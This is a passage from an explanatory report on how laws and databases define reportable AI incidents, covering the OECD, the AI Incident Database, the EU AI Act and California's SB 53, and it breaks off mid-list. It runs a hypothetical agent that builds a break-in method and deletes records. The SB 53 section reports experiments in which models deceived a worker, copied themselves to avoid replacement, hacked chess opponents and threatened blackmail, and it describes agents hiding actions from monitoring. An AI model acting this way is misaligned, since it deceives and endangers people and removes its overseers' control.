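# Harm-based and hazard-based definitions of reportable AI incidents

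## What makes an AI incident reportable, and where is the line between harm and hazard?

AI incident reporting means telling a public authority or other central body about harmful or dangerous events involving AI systems, so that others can avoid a repetition or somebody can be held responsible. Aviation, nuclear power and medicine have long had reporting schemes, but AI has few. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, found that in May 2026 only the European Union, California and New York had laws requiring companies to report AI incidents, and New York's applies only from 2027. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, also count China, whose 2023 rules require providers of generative AI to report illegal content to the government.

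Any law that requires AI incidents to be reported must define "incident", and the hardest choice is whether harm must already have occurred. A harm-based definition covers an event only if it has caused harm. A hazard-based definition also covers events and conditions that could lead to harm but have not. The EU AI Act's definition of "serious incident" is harm-based. California's SB 53 lists four kinds of "critical safety incident", three of which require harm.

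Wei and Heim reviewed 54 papers, laws, databases and policy documents and found no consensus on the meaning of "incident". Some definitions include near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, while others exclude them. One definition includes events where AI "introduced a benefit".

### The OECD's definitions

Much of the later work builds on definitions from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Perset and Aranda (2024) wrote them for *Defining AI incidents and related terms* after surveying more than 30 frameworks, standards and laws. Each definition begins with an "event, circumstance or series of events" in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems is connected to harm. The definitions differ in how the two are connected and how severe the harm must be.

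| OECD term | Connection with harm | Harms |
|---|---|---|
| AI incident | "directly or indirectly leads to" | Injury or damage to health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of human rights, or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights; harm to property, communities or the environment |
| Serious AI incident | "directly or indirectly leads to" | Death or serious harm to health; "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure; serious violations of the same rights; serious harm to property, communities or the environment |
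| AI hazard | "could plausibly lead to" | The same as for an AI incident |
| Serious AI hazard | "could plausibly lead to" | The same as for a serious AI incident, plus disruption that may exceed a society's capacity to cope |

Harm is defined broadly. Harm to health includes harm to mental health, and harm to property includes an organisation's financial losses and damage to its reputation. A developer that infringes copyright while training a model may have caused an incident before anybody uses the product. Hazards are broader still. Perset and Aranda include near misses, and add that a hazard may lie in a system's design, its training or the setting in which it operates.

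The definitions depend heavily on the words "serious" and "plausibly". The paper leaves each jurisdiction to define "serious" and gives no test for "plausibly", which a cautious engineer and a company lawyer could interpret very differently.

This looseness matters little for cataloguing, but a law that penalizes failure to report needs a clearer line between harm and hazard. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, language models sort news coverage into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. If articles about the same event are classified differently, the event gets the most common label, so an event first labelled an incident becomes a hazard when two of its three articles describe a hazard. The monitor leaves out hazards that no journalist has noticed.

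### Near harm and "issues" in the AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue that opened in November 2020, uses a different definition. Its current guide for editors, *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), defines an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is "implicated". The harm need only be alleged because the editors record what public sources report and do not rule on whether it is true.

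An event counts as near harm only if the system helped to start a chain of events that could readily have ended in harm, and something outside the system broke the chain. The guide gives the example of a robot that behaves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power. If the robot instead detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, the event is usually not near harm, because a built-in safeguard prevented the harm. A chatbot's wrong answer is usually not an incident either if nobody relies on it.

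Reports that fall short of this go into a separate class of "issues", for harm or near harm "that has yet to occur or be detected". The class grew out of a backlog of reports that seemed important but met none of the criteria. One described how small alterations to a street sign could fool a machine-learning system, and the AI Incident Database rejected it because "the vulnerability has yet to be exploited". *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) also describes at least nine reports about facial recognition used on Palestinians at Israeli checkpoints. The database's editors had accepted none of them as an incident because no report documented a misidentification. This case is harder, because one could argue that the system's mere existence violates privacy, which would mean the harm had already happened. Whether such a report counts as an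 incident depends on what one counts as harm, and there is no neutral way to decide that for rights.

McGregor and colleagues borrowed the idea of two classes from computer security, which distinguishes a known weakness in web-server software from the exposure of one particular server. The weakness can be repaired before any server is exposed.

### Four rungs between danger and damage

Wei and Heim replace the two-way split with four stages, which they call levels of risk materialisation. One example can illustrate all four. Suppose a company uses an AI agent, a language model that carries out tasks by itself using software tools, to look for security weaknesses in the company's own computers. The agent keeps notes on what worked. After some weeks, the notes amount to a reliable method of breaking into networks, and nobody at the company has noticed.

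The lowest level is the hazard, a set of conditions or capabilities that enables a system to cause harm. The notes are a hazard even while the agent can reach only a closed set of practice machines. If the company then connects the agent to the internet, the hazard is in an environment where it could do damage, which Wei and Heim call a situation. A near miss is an event in which harm is narrowly avoided. For example, the agent obtains a password for a stranger's server, but the server goes down for maintenance before the agent can log in. In a harm event, the agent logs in and deletes the stranger's records.

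| Rung in Wei and Heim | The agent | OECD term | AI Incident Database term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Has a working method, and access only to practice machines | Hazard, if a capability counts as a "circumstance" | Issue |
| Situation | Has the same method and an internet connection | Hazard | Issue |
| Near miss | Has a stranger's password; maintenance happens to keep it out | Hazard | Incident |
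| Harm event | Deletes the stranger's records | Incident | Incident |

A near miss is an incident in one vocabulary and a hazard in the other, so nobody can compare counts of "incidents" from the two sources without reclassifying them. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) announced a plan to align the database's "issues" with the OECD's "hazards". The October 2026 guide still uses the category "issues", and even renaming it would leave the two sources classifying near misses differently. The word "hazard" can also mislead readers, because the OECD's term covers the three lower rungs and Wei and Heim's covers only the lowest.

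If the company's own monitoring software, rather than chance maintenance, had cut off the agent in the third rung, the event would still fit the OECD's wording because it could have led to harm. It would probably no longer count as near harm under the database's test. The guide treats operators and workflows as part of an AI system, so the monitor looks like a built-in safeguard working as designed. Yet the company would have learned that its agent will try to enter other people's computers. Under a reporting law with the same exclusion, that information would go unreported, most often at the companies with the best monitoring.

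### The parts of a reporting definition

The rung is one of six things a reporting definition has to settle. The others are the kind of event or condition, the severity of the harm, the causal link between the AI system and that harm, which contexts are excluded, and whose knowledge starts the duty to report.

Lawmakers usually narrow the definition of an incident by kind of event and severity of harm. A definition can cover any kind of event, as the OECD's does, or only listed events, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model behaves). The OECD sets no minimum level of harm for an ordinary incident. In SB 53, "catastrophic risk" starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

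The OECD accepts an indirect causal contribution from the AI system. Atherton and McGregor give editors a more practical question: would this harm probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system? The checkpoint reports might fail that test too, as McGregor and colleagues concede, because the soldiers could continue to do the same harm without the cameras. The causal chain is short when an agent picks its own targets, but longer and easier to dispute when a person acts on advice they asked a chatbot for.

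Exclusions that seem minor can exempt much of what a reporting rule is meant to cover. SB 53 excludes deceptive behaviour that a developer deliberately provokes in a test, since researchers would otherwise have to report their own experiments. But companies do use exclusions to avoid reporting. Wei and Heim cite Kesari (2023) on American state data breach laws, some of which exempted encrypted data. Companies under those laws did not report breaches in which the thief had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this gap, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

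The last element is the reporting trigger, which is the fact that obliges the person under the duty to report once they know it. The OECD and the AI Incident Database don't need a trigger because they classify cases that others have already made public. A law does need one, and it matters whom the law chooses because different people know about different AI failures. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of failures in cloud services for generative AI, in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents (Yan and colleagues, 2025). If the duty applies only to the developer, it doesn't cover incidents that only a customer or victim has seen until they tell the developer.

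A definition can be broad in one of these parts and narrow in another. The EU's definition of a serious incident includes indirect causes and breaches of fundamental rights, but the harm must have happened. One category of incident in SB 53 requires no injury, but the model must have deceived its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, and thereby shown a materially higher catastrophic risk. The agent with the break-in notes has deceived nobody, so it would not fall into this category on any of the four rungs. The label "hazard-based" therefore describes only one of the six parts, and a harm-based law with a low severity threshold may well produce more reports than a hazard-based one.

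Drafters cannot simply widen every part of a definition at once. Wei and Heim warn that a threshold set too low will overwhelm the authority with reports of doubtful use. Vague rules also cause problems. When American car-safety rules did not make clear which defect documents manufacturers had to hand over, some manufacturers denied that the defects existed or were related to safety.

### Events, capabilities and systems that change

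The difference between the lower two rungs and the upper two matters more for AI than for most machinery. A near miss or a harm event happens at a particular time and place. A capability is something a system can do, and it may persist for months without producing any event. It is latent until it leads to a harm event or a near miss.

Latent capabilities leave none of the traces that events tend to leave, such as a locked account, an angry customer, or a line in a server log. Wei and Heim therefore conclude that a problem that has not yet led to harm or near harm can be found only through other methods, such as model evaluations or red-teaming, in which experts deliberately attack a system to see what it will do. Sometimes only outside experts will be able to find it. A definition that covers capabilities therefore depends on somebody testing for them. A few writers have used "incident" for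 the test result itself. Shevlane and colleagues (2023), whom Wei and Heim cite, used it to mean a concerning or noteworthy result from a model evaluation.

The OECD's wording leaves it unclear whether a capability can count as a hazard. "Circumstance" could include a capability, and Perset and Aranda do count AI-related risks as hazards to the extent that they could lead to incidents. But they also say that hazards are "not simply AI models in general", which suggests that a hazard must be something more specific than a powerful model. A documented ability to break into networks would seem specific enough.

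All this is more pressing because a system's capabilities can change after release, so one thorough round of testing cannot be relied on to find most of the hazards. The OECD's definition of an AI system mentions "adaptiveness after deployment", and Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, considered a model's capacity to evolve before or after deployment as one feature of a standard report form. Systems now change in at least three ways.

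The first is memory. Developers usually freeze a model's weights at release, but an agent can store notes outside the model and read them back later. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) gave agents 97 customer-service tasks from a simulated bank, with four attempts at each and access to about 700 policy documents. With the open-weights model Mistral Large, an agent that learned after each attempt only whether it had succeeded did so 1.6 times as often as one without memory. An agent that also received the correct steps after a failure succeeded 2.6 times as often, and solved 22 of the 84 tasks that the agent without memory never solved. With corrections, the success rate of the stronger Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 24.8% to 39.7%.

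Some of this is less impressive than it sounds, because the agents repeated the same tasks, in the second case after seeing the answer, and the researchers work for the company that makes the memory system. Another result from the same experiments is more relevant to reporting. When Mistral Large, without any retraining, read the notes that Claude Sonnet 5 had built up, its success rate rose 22 percentage points above its baseline without memory. The skill passed between the models as text, so it did not change the amount of computation used to train either one, which is the measure SB 53 uses to pick out models.

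Agents can also acquire tools. *Phronix* (2026) describes an agent that stores working programs with instructions for using them, so it can rerun a solution without working it out from notes. Its store grows by tens of tools per task. The survey *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) reports similar methods across the field, including teams of agents that share what they have learned and agents that turn records of past work into reusable procedures. The third route is further training, which alters the weights. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) treats memory inside and outside the weights as two forms of the same thing.

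Retraining a model and letting an agent write to its own memory are very different for oversight. For robots that keep learning in use, *Physical AI* (2026) recommends that developers update the model offline, test it on old and new tasks and against safety constraints, and release it only once it has met thresholds fixed in advance. This procedure gives someone a chance to discover a new hazard, but an agent that writes itself a note goes through no such check. Tablan and colleagues list a "fresh evaluation and safety cycle" among the drawbacks of retraining that memory avoids.

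An agent's improvement at its job does not show that it is safe. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) states that "Capability Evidence Is Not Safety Evidence" and that an evaluation shows a change was safe only if it also checks the properties that safety depends on. A company that tracks how many weak points its agent finds each week would see the number rise and could mistake the increase for good news.

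Under a harm-based definition, the authorities would learn of the break-in agent after it had deleted a stranger's records. If the definition also covered near misses, they might learn of it earlier, provided that the agent tried and failed and someone noticed. A definition that also covered capabilities could require a report on the day the method first worked. But if companies must report only what they know, a company that last tested the agent before its memory began to fill would have nothing to report.

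## What must be reported under the EU AI Act?

The EU AI Act requires companies to report "serious incidents", and an event counts as one only if it has led to harm. Other articles require companies to tell the authorities about a system that merely presents a risk. These duties are hazard-based, though the Act doesn't call them incident reporting. EU lawmakers have postponed them until December 2027 at the earliest.

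### The definition of a serious incident

The Act defines a "serious incident" in point 49 of *Article 3*, cited here from the European Commission's online edition. The definition covers incidents and malfunctions that lead, "directly or indirectly", to one of four harms. The Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains how the Commission would apply each of them to high-risk AI systems, the Act's category for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. The deadlines below run from the day the company becomes aware of the serious incident. They come from artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, an unofficial copy of the reporting article.

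| Harm in Article 3(49) | The Commission's reading in the draft | Latest report |
|---|---|---|
| (a) "the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health" | Includes temporary impairment of a body function, a condition that requires a hospital stay, and serious psychological disease | 10 days for a death, otherwise 15 |
| (b) "a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure" | Includes equipment that takes years to replace and essential records that nobody can reliably restore | 2 days |
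| (c) "the infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights" | Only infringements that significantly interfere with rights on a large scale | 15 days |
| (d) "serious harm to property or the environment" | Property that can no longer serve its purpose, with damage above 5% of the purchase price; contaminated resources; disrupted ecosystems | 15 days |

An incident alone does not trigger a duty to report. The Act does not define "incident", and the Commission's examples are mild: misclassifications, a significant drop in accuracy, temporary downtime and unexpected behaviour. A malfunction includes any failure to reach the performance stated in the technical documentation. A system that has learned to do more than its documentation describes fits these descriptions poorly, although "unexpected system behaviour" might cover it if read broadly.

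The phrase "directly or indirectly" is broad. The Commission treats an incident as a cause if the harm would not, or probably would not, have happened in that form without it, even if a human decision came in between. Its examples include a patient who suffers after a physician relies on an AI system's misreading of a medical image, and an employer who considers only the applicants that a biased screening tool let through. But the Commission requires that the harm arise from the system's intended purpose or reasonably foreseeable misuse, which excludes users' unexpected errors.

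Under Article 73, a provider (the company that develops an AI system or sells it under its own name) must report an incident once it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or the reasonable likelihood of one. It may send an incomplete report first. Uncertainty about the harm itself is covered in less detail, but the Commission asks for a precautionary report if it is still unclear at the two-day deadline whether a disruption of infrastructure is irreversible.

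### Breaches of rights that injure nobody

An incident can fall under point (c) without injuring anyone or damaging anything, because point (c) requires a breach of a legal obligation. If a recruitment system excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender, the breach occurs when they are excluded, even if they never learn the reason. The Commission's other examples include an insurer's tool that infers genetic predispositions from pharmacy purchases and raises some customers' premiums without their consent, and an electricity-rationing system that cuts off poor districts first because it uses a proxy for household income.

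This part of the definition is still harm-based, because the infringement must have already happened. For example, a screening tool that would discriminate has not infringed anyone's rights if it has not yet screened anyone.

The Act does not say how many people an infringement must affect to be reportable under point (c). The Commission's draft asks for reports only of infringements "on a large scale", because authorities would otherwise receive a flow of reports that call for no action. This limit is practical but legally debatable. Point (c) is the only one of the four points without the word "serious", whereas the OECD's otherwise similar definition of a serious AI incident requires a serious violation. The limit is also hard to reconcile with one of the draft's own examples of indirect causation, in which a single person loses a loan because of a wrong credit score. Under the large-scale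 test, that refusal would not be reportable unless many other people were affected too.

The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that industry has widely criticized the definition's terms as vague or undefined. The draft would clarify some of them for companies, but only a court can decide whether the Commission's narrow reading of point (c) is right.

### Near misses, and the words lost since 2021

The Commission cites the OECD's distinction between incidents and hazards in the draft but never mentions near misses. When it addresses potential harm, it usually decides against requiring a report.

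For example, NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, treats an infrastructure incident as significant if it "has caused or is capable of causing" severe disruption. In applying this definition to the AI Act, the Commission includes only incidents that have caused such disruption, and only if the disruption is irreversible. A fault that blacked out a region for a day would probably not qualify unless it also killed or seriously injured someone, or did lasting damage.

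The Commission takes the view that a "widespread infringement" is reportable under the Act only if it is also a serious incident. Article 3(61) defines the term to include unlawful acts "likely to harm" the collective interests of people in several member states, which would be a hazard-based trigger if read alone. The structure of Article 73 supports the Commission's view, because the two-day deadline that Article 73(3) sets for widespread infringements applies to the report required by paragraph 1, which concerns only serious incidents.

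Averted harm counts in one case, because the Commission's definition of serious harm to health includes any medical or surgical intervention that prevents a life-threatening injury or lasting impairment. Suppose an AI system that ranks emergency calls puts a heart attack near the bottom of the queue. If surgeons then have to operate to save the patient, this is a serious incident. It isn't one if a dispatcher notices the ranking and sends an ambulance straight away, even though the system made the same mistake.

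The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 would have covered the dispatcher's case. It defined a serious incident as one that "directly or indirectly leads, might have led or might lead" to harm, which included near misses and some hazards. The change seems to have come from the member states, whose Council left out "might have led or might lead" in its negotiating text of December 2022. The European Parliament kept those words in its version of June 2023, but the Act adopted in 2024 follows the Council. Its recitals list the harms but give no reason for removing potential harm. The Commission now raises a concern about useless reports in relation to fundamental rights. That concern may have played a part in the change, since it applies more strongly to events that only might lead to harm.

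The same negotiations added fundamental rights to the definition. The 2021 text had covered them separately, in the reporting article. The definition therefore lists more kinds of harm than it did in 2021, but it covers a harm only after it has happened. This is hard to reconcile with the first aim the Commission gives for the scheme, an early warning system that identifies risks "at an early stage".

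### Who reports to whom

Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems on the EU market to report to the market surveillance authority (the national product-safety regulator) of the country where the incident occurred. A deployer (an organisation that uses the system) must immediately tell the provider first and then the authority. The Commission interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. A deployer that cannot reach the provider takes over the provider's duties.

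After reporting, the provider must investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. It must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. The Commission counts changing log files and overwriting training data as such alterations. An agent that writes to its own memory could destroy this kind of evidence by continuing to work, and the draft does not address this problem.

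Companies in several industries report much less under Article 73 because other laws already cover them. Under the AI Act, makers of AI medical devices report only infringements of fundamental rights. They report injuries under medical-device law, so they would usually report the misread medical image in the Commission's example to a different authority. The same restriction applies to high-risk systems in energy, water and transport where providers already have equivalent reporting duties. Article 73 does not cover systems built into cars and aircraft.

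Article 55 sets a separate rule for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a risk specific to the most capable models that can spread at scale through the products built on them. Providers of these models must "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The reports go to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The Commission has said that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

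Article 55 sets no deadline in days. It applies to AI models, the components on which developers build systems, whereas the definition in Article 3(49) concerns AI systems. The European Commission acknowledges the mismatch and refers providers to a code of practice and separate guidelines. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes "reasonably foreseeable" negative effects, so a model can come under Article 55 because of harm it might do, but its provider files an incident report only if the model has caused harm.

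### What the 2026 amendment delayed

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It left Article 3(49) unchanged but postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the main rules on high-risk systems. These sections now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices and toys.

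The amendment does not postpone Article 73, which is in Chapter IX, so the article has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the date artificialintelligenceact.eu also gives. But it binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are postponed. The law firm Pinsent Masons listed incident reporting among the high-risk rules when it described the planned delay. In practice, Article 73 probably binds nobody before December 2027.

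Many systems may remain exempt for longer. Under the amended Article 111(2), a high-risk system already on the market when the rules start comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. Parliament and Council explain that the exemption also covers further copies of the same model if the design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A recruitment tool first sold in 2027 could stay outside Article 73 for years. The amendment does not specify whether such a tool's design changes when it keeps a memory and learns new skills from its work, so someone will have to decide.

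The amendment also changes who receives some reports. A company or corporate group that makes both a general-purpose model and a high-risk system built on that model will generally report serious incidents involving the system to the AI Office instead of a national authority. The AI Office must then pass the information on. Exceptions include critical infrastructure and products covered by EU safety law.

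Article 55 kept its original date. National Law Review lists reporting among the duties for general-purpose models that the amendment did not change. These duties have applied since August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Article 55 currently contains the only incident-reporting duty in the Act that clearly binds anyone.

The Commission's guidance on Article 73 is also late. The Act required it by 2 August 2025, and the Commission opened a consultation on a draft that September. It had not published a final version by late July 2026, according to FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, a review by a privacy think tank. The Commission did publish a reporting template for general-purpose models in November 2025.

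### Duties to report a risk

Paragraph 2 of the European Commission's *Article 20* applies even if no harm has occurred. A provider that becomes aware that its high-risk system "presents a risk" must immediately investigate the causes and inform the market surveillance authority.

The European Commission's *Article 79* takes the phrase "presents a risk" from a 2019 regulation on product safety, where it describes a product that could harm health, safety or other public interests to a degree beyond what is reasonable and acceptable in normal or foreseeable use. Article 79 narrows this to risks to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, so a system that endangers only property or the environment does not qualify. The Act defines risk as the combination of how probable a harm is and how severe it would be. These definitions describe a hazard in the ordinary sense, and the "reasonable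 and acceptable" threshold excludes trivial ones.

It is less clear whether a provider must report a risk when its system breaks no rule. Article 20 requires the provider to tell the authority "in particular" about the "nature of the non-compliance", which suggests that the article was written with breaches in mind. But Article 82 lets authorities demand action on a high-risk system that follows all the rules and still presents a risk. A provider that discovered it had such a system would be wise to report it, but could argue that it doesn't have to.

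The reporting threshold is lower for deployers than for providers, who must know of a risk before they have to report it. Under paragraph 5 of the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must report a risk and stop using the system when they have "reason to consider" that using it according to its instructions "may result" in one. An employer that suspects its screening tool of bias would have to report it and go back to reading applications by hand, which gives the employer a strong incentive not to investigate closely.

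Under Article 79, an authority with sufficient reason to think that an AI system presents a risk must evaluate the system, even if no one has filed a report. If the authority finds that the system breaks the rules, it can order the company to correct, withdraw or recall it, and the company has at most 15 working days to comply.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 20* gives December 2027 and August 2028 as the starting dates for the provider's duty to tell authorities about a risky system, because Article 20, like Article 26, is in the postponed part of Chapter III. Article 79 is not in that part, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 79* gives August 2026 as its starting date. National authorities can therefore already examine a risky system, at least in law, but for another year or more no company has a duty under Articles 20 or 26 to tell them about one.

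### The Code of Practice

For general-purpose models, the nearest equivalent is in the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. According to the Commission, Commitment 9 of the code's safety and security chapter helps providers show that they comply with Article 55.

Commitment 9 of the Code uses the 2-, 10- and 15-day deadlines from Article 73 and adds a 5-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches. These include the theft of a model's weights and cases in which a model copies its own weights out of the company's control. Companies must report such a breach even if it has not yet injured anyone. The danger is what the new holder could do with the model, so the Code comes close to a hazard-based definition here, although it still requires an event to have occurred.

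The Code also requires some reports that don't depend on a serious incident. Before releasing a model, a signatory must give the AI Office a Model Report explaining why the model's systemic risks are acceptable. The report resembles a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. The signatory must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. The Code's examples include serious incidents, near misses, and material changes in the model's capabilities through further training or access to new tools. Even without such grounds, a signatory must generally send an update at least every six months for its most capable models.

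This is the only place in the EU's rules for general-purpose models where a near miss or a new capability can by itself require a company to inform the AI Office. But it is part of a code of practice, and Parliament and Council state in the 2026 amendment that such codes have "limited legal effect" and create no presumption that a signatory complies with the Act. A company that has not signed does not have to submit a Model Report under the Code, though it must show in some other way that it meets Article 55.

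### A new capability and no harm

| Provision | Who must act | What starts the duty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | A serious incident | August 2026 on paper, probably December 2027 in practice |
| Article 55 | Provider of a model with systemic risk | A serious incident | Since August 2025 |
| Article 20(2) | Provider of a high-risk system | Knowledge that the system presents a risk | December 2027 or August 2028 |
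| Article 26(5) | Deployer of a high-risk system | Reason to consider that normal use may present a risk | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Article 79(2) | National authority | Sufficient reason to consider that a system presents a risk | August 2026 |
| Code, Commitment 9 | Signatory | A serious incident or a serious cybersecurity breach | Published July 2025 |
| Code, Model Report | Signatory | Reasonable grounds to believe that the safety justification no longer holds | Published July 2025 |

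The company running the agent described earlier, whose notes have grown into a reliable method of breaking into networks, probably has nothing to report under any of these provisions. Searching one's own computers for weaknesses is generally not a high-risk use under the Act, so Articles 20, 26 and 73 do not apply. They would not apply even if the agent deleted a stranger's records. A broader definition of "incident" would not change this, because these articles cover only high-risk systems.

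Different rules apply to the developer of the underlying model if the model carries systemic risk. Suppose its own testers find that the model, once it has a memory, can break into networks in the same way. Article 55 requires no incident report, since no harm has occurred. Under the Code, whether the finding requires an update to the AI Office depends on how the developer justified the release in its Model Report. If it argued that the model could not do this, the finding invalidates that argument and the developer must send an update. If it assumed that the model could, and relied on monitoring and filters to prevent misuse, its argument may still hold, and the AI Office might then hear of the finding only in the next routine update.

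The test might also take place before release. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market", so a developer could argue that it owes no report about an unreleased model, even if the testers' finding is alarming. This exclusion is relevant to the break-ins of summer 2026.

The risk-based duties would require more when the system is high-risk. If the provider of a recruitment tool discovers that the tool can now infer applicants' ethnicity from their CVs, but no employer has yet rejected anyone as a result, Article 73 requires nothing. Once Article 20 applies, the provider would have to inform the authority if the risk of discrimination exceeded an acceptable level. An employer that noticed the problem first would have to report its suspicion and stop using the tool.

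A capability can be reported only after someone finds it. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale, but Article 3(25) describes this monitoring as collecting and reviewing "experience gained from the use" of a system. If a capability has not yet appeared in use, providers have no such experience of it to review.

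## What must be reported under California's SB 53 and the state laws that followed it?

California's SB 53 requires developers of the largest AI models to report "critical safety incidents". Three of the four kinds of incident require harm, and the fourth requires the model to have deceived its developer. New York and Illinois have since adopted the same definition. All three states also require the biggest developers to send the authorities confidential summaries of the risks they find in their own use of their models, even if no incident has occurred.

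### The four kinds of incident

SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained or started to train a foundation model using more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The wording below comes from Counsel Stack, an online legal library.

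| Kind of incident | Definition | Harm required |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of or tampering with weights | Unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their modification or removal, that "results in death or bodily injury" | Death or any bodily injury |
| Catastrophe | "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" | On the natural reading, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
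| Loss of control | "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury" | Death or any bodily injury |
| Deception | A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk" | None |

The bodily injury need not be serious, so one broken wrist would be enough under the provisions on model weights and loss of control. Property damage alone is never enough under either provision. If a developer lost control of a model and it wiped a hospital's billing records at a cost of $20 million, the developer would have nothing to report unless someone was also injured. The law does not define "loss of control", so the developer is the first to judge whether it has happened.

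A theft of weights becomes reportable only when it leads to an injury. By then the thief may have been running the model for months on computers the developer cannot see, and the developer would have to learn of the injury and trace it to the stolen copy. The EU's Code of Practice gives its signatories five days to report such a theft, even if it has injured nobody.

The provision on catastrophes is narrower than the word suggests. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft "with no meaningful human oversight", or evades the control of its developer or user. A cyberattack that caused $2 billion in damage would probably fall outside the definition if a criminal directed the model through every step, because a human would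 be overseeing it. The law also excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible elsewhere in a similar form, and it does not count a fall in a company's share price as damage.

SB 53 requires a developer that finds that a critical safety incident could soon kill or seriously injure someone to tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours, according to the reporting section as reproduced by Counsel Stack. This duty applies only once there is a critical safety incident, so unless the model has deceived its developer, somebody must already have suffered harm. In its September review of the bill, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) gave the example of a developer that detects that its model "helped develop a bioweapon". If nobody has released the weapon, the case does not clearly fit any of the four kinds of incident, so SB 53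 does not seem to require the developer to call the police, though any sensible company would.

### What a developer would have to prove about deception

The deception provision has five elements, and a developer must report only if all five are present.

| Element | An event that lacks it |
|---|---|
| The model uses "deceptive techniques" | An agent switches off a log and openly records that it did so |
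| It uses them "against the frontier developer" | An agent lies to a customer or a stranger |
| It does so to subvert the developer's "controls or monitoring" | An agent falsely tells its developer that it has finished a report |
| It does so outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" | Researchers build a test to see whether the model will deceive them, and it does |
| The manner "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk" | An agent hides from monitoring that it took a shortcut on a harmless task |

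Some of these are fairly easy to establish, since a company's own records will usually show whom the model misled and what a test was for. The exclusion for evaluations covers only tests designed to elicit deception, so it should not apply if a model tampers with its monitoring during a test of its programming skill. The text also does not require the deception to succeed, so an attempt that the developer's monitoring caught could be reportable. Such an attempt would usually not count as near harm under the AI Incident Database's definition.

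Deception itself is harder to prove, because the law does not define it. If an agent writes in its log that it made no outside connections when it had made several, the entry could be concealment or an ordinary error. The developer could rerun the task many times and check whether false entries become more common when the model has something to hide, but a developer that would rather not report has little reason to do this.

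The hardest element to assess is the increase in catastrophic risk, and the law gives no baseline for measuring it. If a developer's last risk assessment already assumed that the model might deceive its monitors, the developer could argue that an actual deception only confirmed the estimate. A "catastrophic risk" must also be "foreseeable and material", so the developer has to judge whether a material risk has materially increased. Deceiving a monitor is arguably a way of evading the developer's control, one of the three kinds of conduct in the definition, but the developer must still connect it to harm on the scale that the law calls catastrophic. Companies have little experience to base that judgement on.

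The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cited several experiments as early evidence that AI might escape human control. In one, OpenAI's GPT-4 told a TaskRabbit worker that it was a person with impaired vision to get help with a puzzle meant to block bots. In others, a model due for replacement inserted its own code into the computer meant for its successor, models losing at chess tried to hack the opposing program, and Claude 4 indicated that it would blackmail an engineer. Probably none of these would be reportable under the deception provision, because GPT-4 deceived the worker rather than OpenAI, blackmail is a threat rather than a deception, and all of them took place in research settings. California could learn of these experiments without a report because the researchers had published the results, but the same behaviour inside a company might never become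 public.

The provision does not cover a dangerous skill used without deception, so it does not apply to the agent with the break-in notes unless the agent hides something from its developer. California officials had to apply this wording in August 2026, after AI agents broke into outside companies' systems.

### How California narrowed the definition

California's earlier bill was hazard-based. SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, defined an "AI safety incident" as one that demonstrably increases the risk of critical harm, according to the law blog Inside Global Tech. The incident had to take one of four forms:

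- a model acting on its own in a way that no user had requested
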